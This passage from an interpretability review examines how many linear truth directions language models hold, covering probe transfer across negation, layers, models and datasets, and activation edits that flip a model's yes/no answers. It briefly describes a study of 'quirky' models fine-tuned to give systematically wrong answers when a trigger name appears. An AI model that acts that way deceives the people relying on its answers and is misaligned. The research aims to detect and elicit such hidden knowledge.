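| Kind of statement | Original vector | After removing the pooled δ |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Affirmative, false | (−2, −3) | (0, −3) |
| Negated, true | (2, −3) | (0, −3) |
| Negated, false | (−2, 3) | (0, 3) |

With equal numbers of each kind, true statements average (2, 0) and false ones (−2, 0). The pooled δ is therefore (4, 0), and projecting it out sets the first activation to zero. A linear probe trained on the mixture then does no better than chance. But a positive second activation still means "true" among affirmative statements and "false" among negated ones, so a probe trained on either group alone makes no errors.

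The example also reproduces the backwards ranking, since a probe along the affirmative difference, with weights (2, 3), gives true negated statements a score of 2·2 + 3·(−3) = −5 and false ones a score of 5. A probe along (1, 0) ranks both groups correctly, so one direction is enough to read truth in both polarities. The removal count is still two because the affirmative difference (4, 6) and the negated difference (4, −6) are not parallel.

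These two differences have a cosine of −0.38, close to the −0.415 that Vicidomini measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the two differences Vicidomini measured are equally long, projecting out the pooled δ leaves 84% of each one's length.

Without polarity labels, a method can find the polarity direction before the general truth direction. Vicidomini took the difference between the true and false version of each fact, mixed affirmative and negated facts, and computed the direction along which these differences are largest. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction and 0.157 with the general one. The differences in the example, (4, 6) and (4, −6), are also largest along the second activation, where true and false swap sides.

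The number of directions also seems to change with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues trained a logistic probe at each layer on plain city statements and tested it on negated ones. Its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but it classified negated statements well in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property.

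Poulis and colleagues removed no directions, so this is evidence about readouts. Probes can transfer well even when the removal count is above one. If the affirmative difference were (4, 0.4) and the negated one (4, −0.4), a probe trained on either group would work on both. Projecting out the pooled δ would still leave a gap of 0.4 in each group, which a new probe could read if the statements vary little in that direction.

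Whether probes transfer to negation also varies between models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes transferred, meaning only that their AUROC was above 0.5, on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers attribute the trend to the models' general ability, but they probed only one layer per model, so some failures may come from the choice of layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version.

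### One axis against a full probe

Vicidomini also compared a single axis with a full linear probe, using pairs of affirmative statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The axis is again the direction along which the pair differences are largest, and the full probe is a logistic regression on all 1,536 activations. CounterFact is a collection of facts, many of them obscure, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

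| Material | Pairs | AUC, single axis | AUC, full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The full probe is linear, so it ranks statements along a single direction, as the axis does. The axis follows the largest differences, while the probe's direction was trained to classify. On the mixed material, the probe reaches 0.841, so the axis's 0.638 is not evidence that one direction is too few. Vicidomini interprets the gap differently, as a sign that truth occupies more dimensions when the model doesn't know the facts or when the material is mixed.

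The gap is also consistent with the theorem about equal means, which describes what remains after projecting out δ, not how well δ or any other axis classifies. In the earlier Gaussian example, δ was a less accurate probe than the logistic direction, yet removing it left nothing to decode. Vicidomini's axis also may not be close to δ. In the polarity example, the direction of the largest differences is perpendicular to the pooled δ.

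Across 14 models, the gap on CounterFact ranged from 0.007 to 0.150. Vicidomini reports that it shrinks within each model family as knowledge of the facts increases, but the published figures only partly support this. In both the Gemma and Granite families, the model with more knowledge of the facts had the larger gap. Removing the final full stop from the input, which makes the answer word the last token, reduced the average gap across six models from 0.094 to 0.016.

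### Other kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth, which were definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They also tested cases in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user, and cases in which the prompt asks for false statements. Probes trained on one of the five kinds worked well on the other four but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the added cases. A probe trained on everything together worked on all of them, so one direction can be used to read out truth across datasets even when probes trained on individual datasets don't transfer.

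The researchers then used iterative nullspace projection in stages. They first removed five directions fitted to all the data, each of which was accurate across all domains, then three shared by four kinds of truth, and then six shared by three kinds. They could still find four directions per domain that classified that domain accurately and the others at close to chance. These are readout counts, and they depend on when the researchers chose to stop. By comparison, the theorem about equal means implies that projecting out at most five mean differences would guard all five kinds of truth on the statements used to compute those differences.

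Another experiment used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time, and new probes for the other kinds still classified perfectly. LEACE removes one direction for a two-class label, so the mean differences of the five kinds can't all be parallel, and the removal count for this collection is at least two. Erasing several kinds at once would narrow the count down further.

### True, false and neither

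In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give a different argument for more than one dimension. They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added a third class of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model can't have learned anything about these, so they labeled them neither true nor false.

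In 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, researchers trained one probe to separate true statements from the other two classes of statements and another to separate false statements from the rest. They argue that the two probe directions would be opposites if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis. They measured this with the effective rank, which is 1 for exactly opposite directions and 2 for perpendicular directions of equal length. It averaged 1.73 for support vector machines and 1.93 for the researchers' own method, which learns from every token in the statement.

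This result concerns what probes can read out, and the third class may produce it. Suppose the three classes are equally large, with average vectors (1, 1) for true statements, (−1, 1) for false ones and (0, −2) for neither. The true average minus the average of the other two classes is (1.5, 1.5), and the same calculation for false statements gives (−1.5, 1.5). These directions are perpendicular, yet the true and false averages differ only in the first activation. The second activation could record whether the model recognizes the names. Projecting out the difference between the true and false averages would still guard the distinction between true and false statements with one removal.

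### Directions that switch a model's answers

The most direct evidence on the editing count comes from Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*. They asked five Qwen and Gemma models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. For each model they searched for between one and five orthogonal vectors with three properties:

- adding the vector to the activations for a false statement makes the model answer "Yes";
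- projecting it out for a true statement makes the model answer "No";
- neither edit changes the model's responses to unrelated instructions much.

They then drew 64 random combinations of the vectors, using no negative weights, and projected each one out at every layer and token. They call the set of all such combinations a cone. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
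|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

In the larger models, at least five orthogonal directions can switch the answers. The low scores for smaller models are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.1% with two directions but 78.9% with four. Any two of four working vectors should also work as a pair, so the lower score probably reflects a failed search rather than a shortage of directions.

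The results don't establish that the model uses five separate truth signals, because five orthogonal directions can all act on one linear score, as the example with β shows. The vectors may also control the word "Yes" more than the truth of the statement. The search rewards "Yes" for false statements and "No" for true ones, and a direction that only makes "Yes" more likely does both. A model that answered "No" to everything after the removal would score 100% on true statements. Asking the model to answer "No" when a statement is true would help distinguish the two explanations.

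Yu and colleagues also compared the vectors with the mean-difference direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector's cosine with it was 0.12 to 0.23, and the others' were all below 0.00000001. They conclude that the other vectors capture additional structure. But the search procedure probably forced the others' cosines to be near zero, because even random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.017.

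Directions that detect truth well can still be poor for steering a model's answers. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along the directions from their staged procedure, using 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which changed the ratio between the two probabilities by about 5% and 7%. They suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with agreement with the user, which doesn't help on factual questions.

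Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad edited unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is in". They moved the last activation vector both ways along a direction and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. Across 48 combinations of model and dataset, the standardized effect was 0.439 for their own direction, 0.411 for one from Bürger and colleagues' method, and 0.155 for the mean difference. These results rank the directions but don't show how many truth directions there are. The low result for the mean difference also fits poorly with Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments, where the mean difference δ worked at least as well as the logistic direction.

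### Which direction reads new datasets best

Transfer studies test whether a direction found on one dataset still ranks statements correctly on another, so they are evidence only about the readout count. The logistic direction usually ranks statements better on the original data because it corrects for noise, but that correction may not carry over to another dataset.

Suppose the first activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the second activation contains only the same noise. A logistic probe subtracts the second from the first and makes no errors, while δ uses only the first and is 69% accurate. If the second activation contains unrelated noise of the same size in a new dataset, subtracting it adds noise instead of removing it. The logistic probe's accuracy then falls to 64%, while δ's stays at 69%.

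Marks and Tegmark found that mean-difference probes generalize as well as other kinds. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) reports a harder test. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when Bob appears. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. The table gives AUROC averaged over the models. In the inference task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

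| Probe | All datasets | Addition | Subtraction | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

CCS averaged 0.66, though it used different activations. The mean difference scored highest overall because the probes that correct for noise transferred worse on arithmetic, as in the example. On the inference task, the ranking was nearly reversed.

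Later results don't clearly favor either direction. On negated statements, Bao and colleagues found negligible differences between mean-difference, logistic, support vector and neural-network probes from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards. Ying and colleagues chose logistic regression because it transferred best between the kinds of truth they studied, but they had used logistic probes to pick the candidate layers, which may have favored it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that mean-difference probes transfer poorly, but their test included the "neither" class, which was not in those probes' training data.

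The choice of training data seems to matter more than the type of probe. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the mean difference between right and wrong answers from 50 questions and used this direction to answer multiple-choice tests. In five models, its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of that of a logistic probe trained on the same questions. In three small models, a direction computed from science questions was 5 to 20 points more accurate than the model's own choices in biology, but 11 to 27 points less accurate at choosing plausible sentence endings. On TruthfulQA it gained 5 to 13 points, while a direction computed from TruthfulQA gained 38 to 45.

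Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for different tests were mostly close to perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.31. Since the directions are mean differences, this would imply a removal count of about three for three tests. However, sampling error pulls the cosines towards zero when each direction comes from only 50 questions.

For logistic directions, a low cosine is even weaker evidence of separate truth directions. If the data vary only along the first activation, probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) rank every statement identically, yet their cosine is 0.1. In Ying and colleagues' data, the cosine between the definitional and empirical probes was close to zero, but transfer from one to the other had an AUROC of 0.99. Across all pairs of datasets, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while the covariance-weighted similarity explained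 98%.

When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the probe directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those for the plain statement, and transfer between the two formats dropped sharply in some layers. The instruction also improved transfer between tasks. At layer 25, probes trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts without an instruction and 1.00 with one.

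Probes trained on simple city statements still did badly on harder ones, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on the longer lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists themselves. The truth of these statements was therefore linearly decodable, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter lists.
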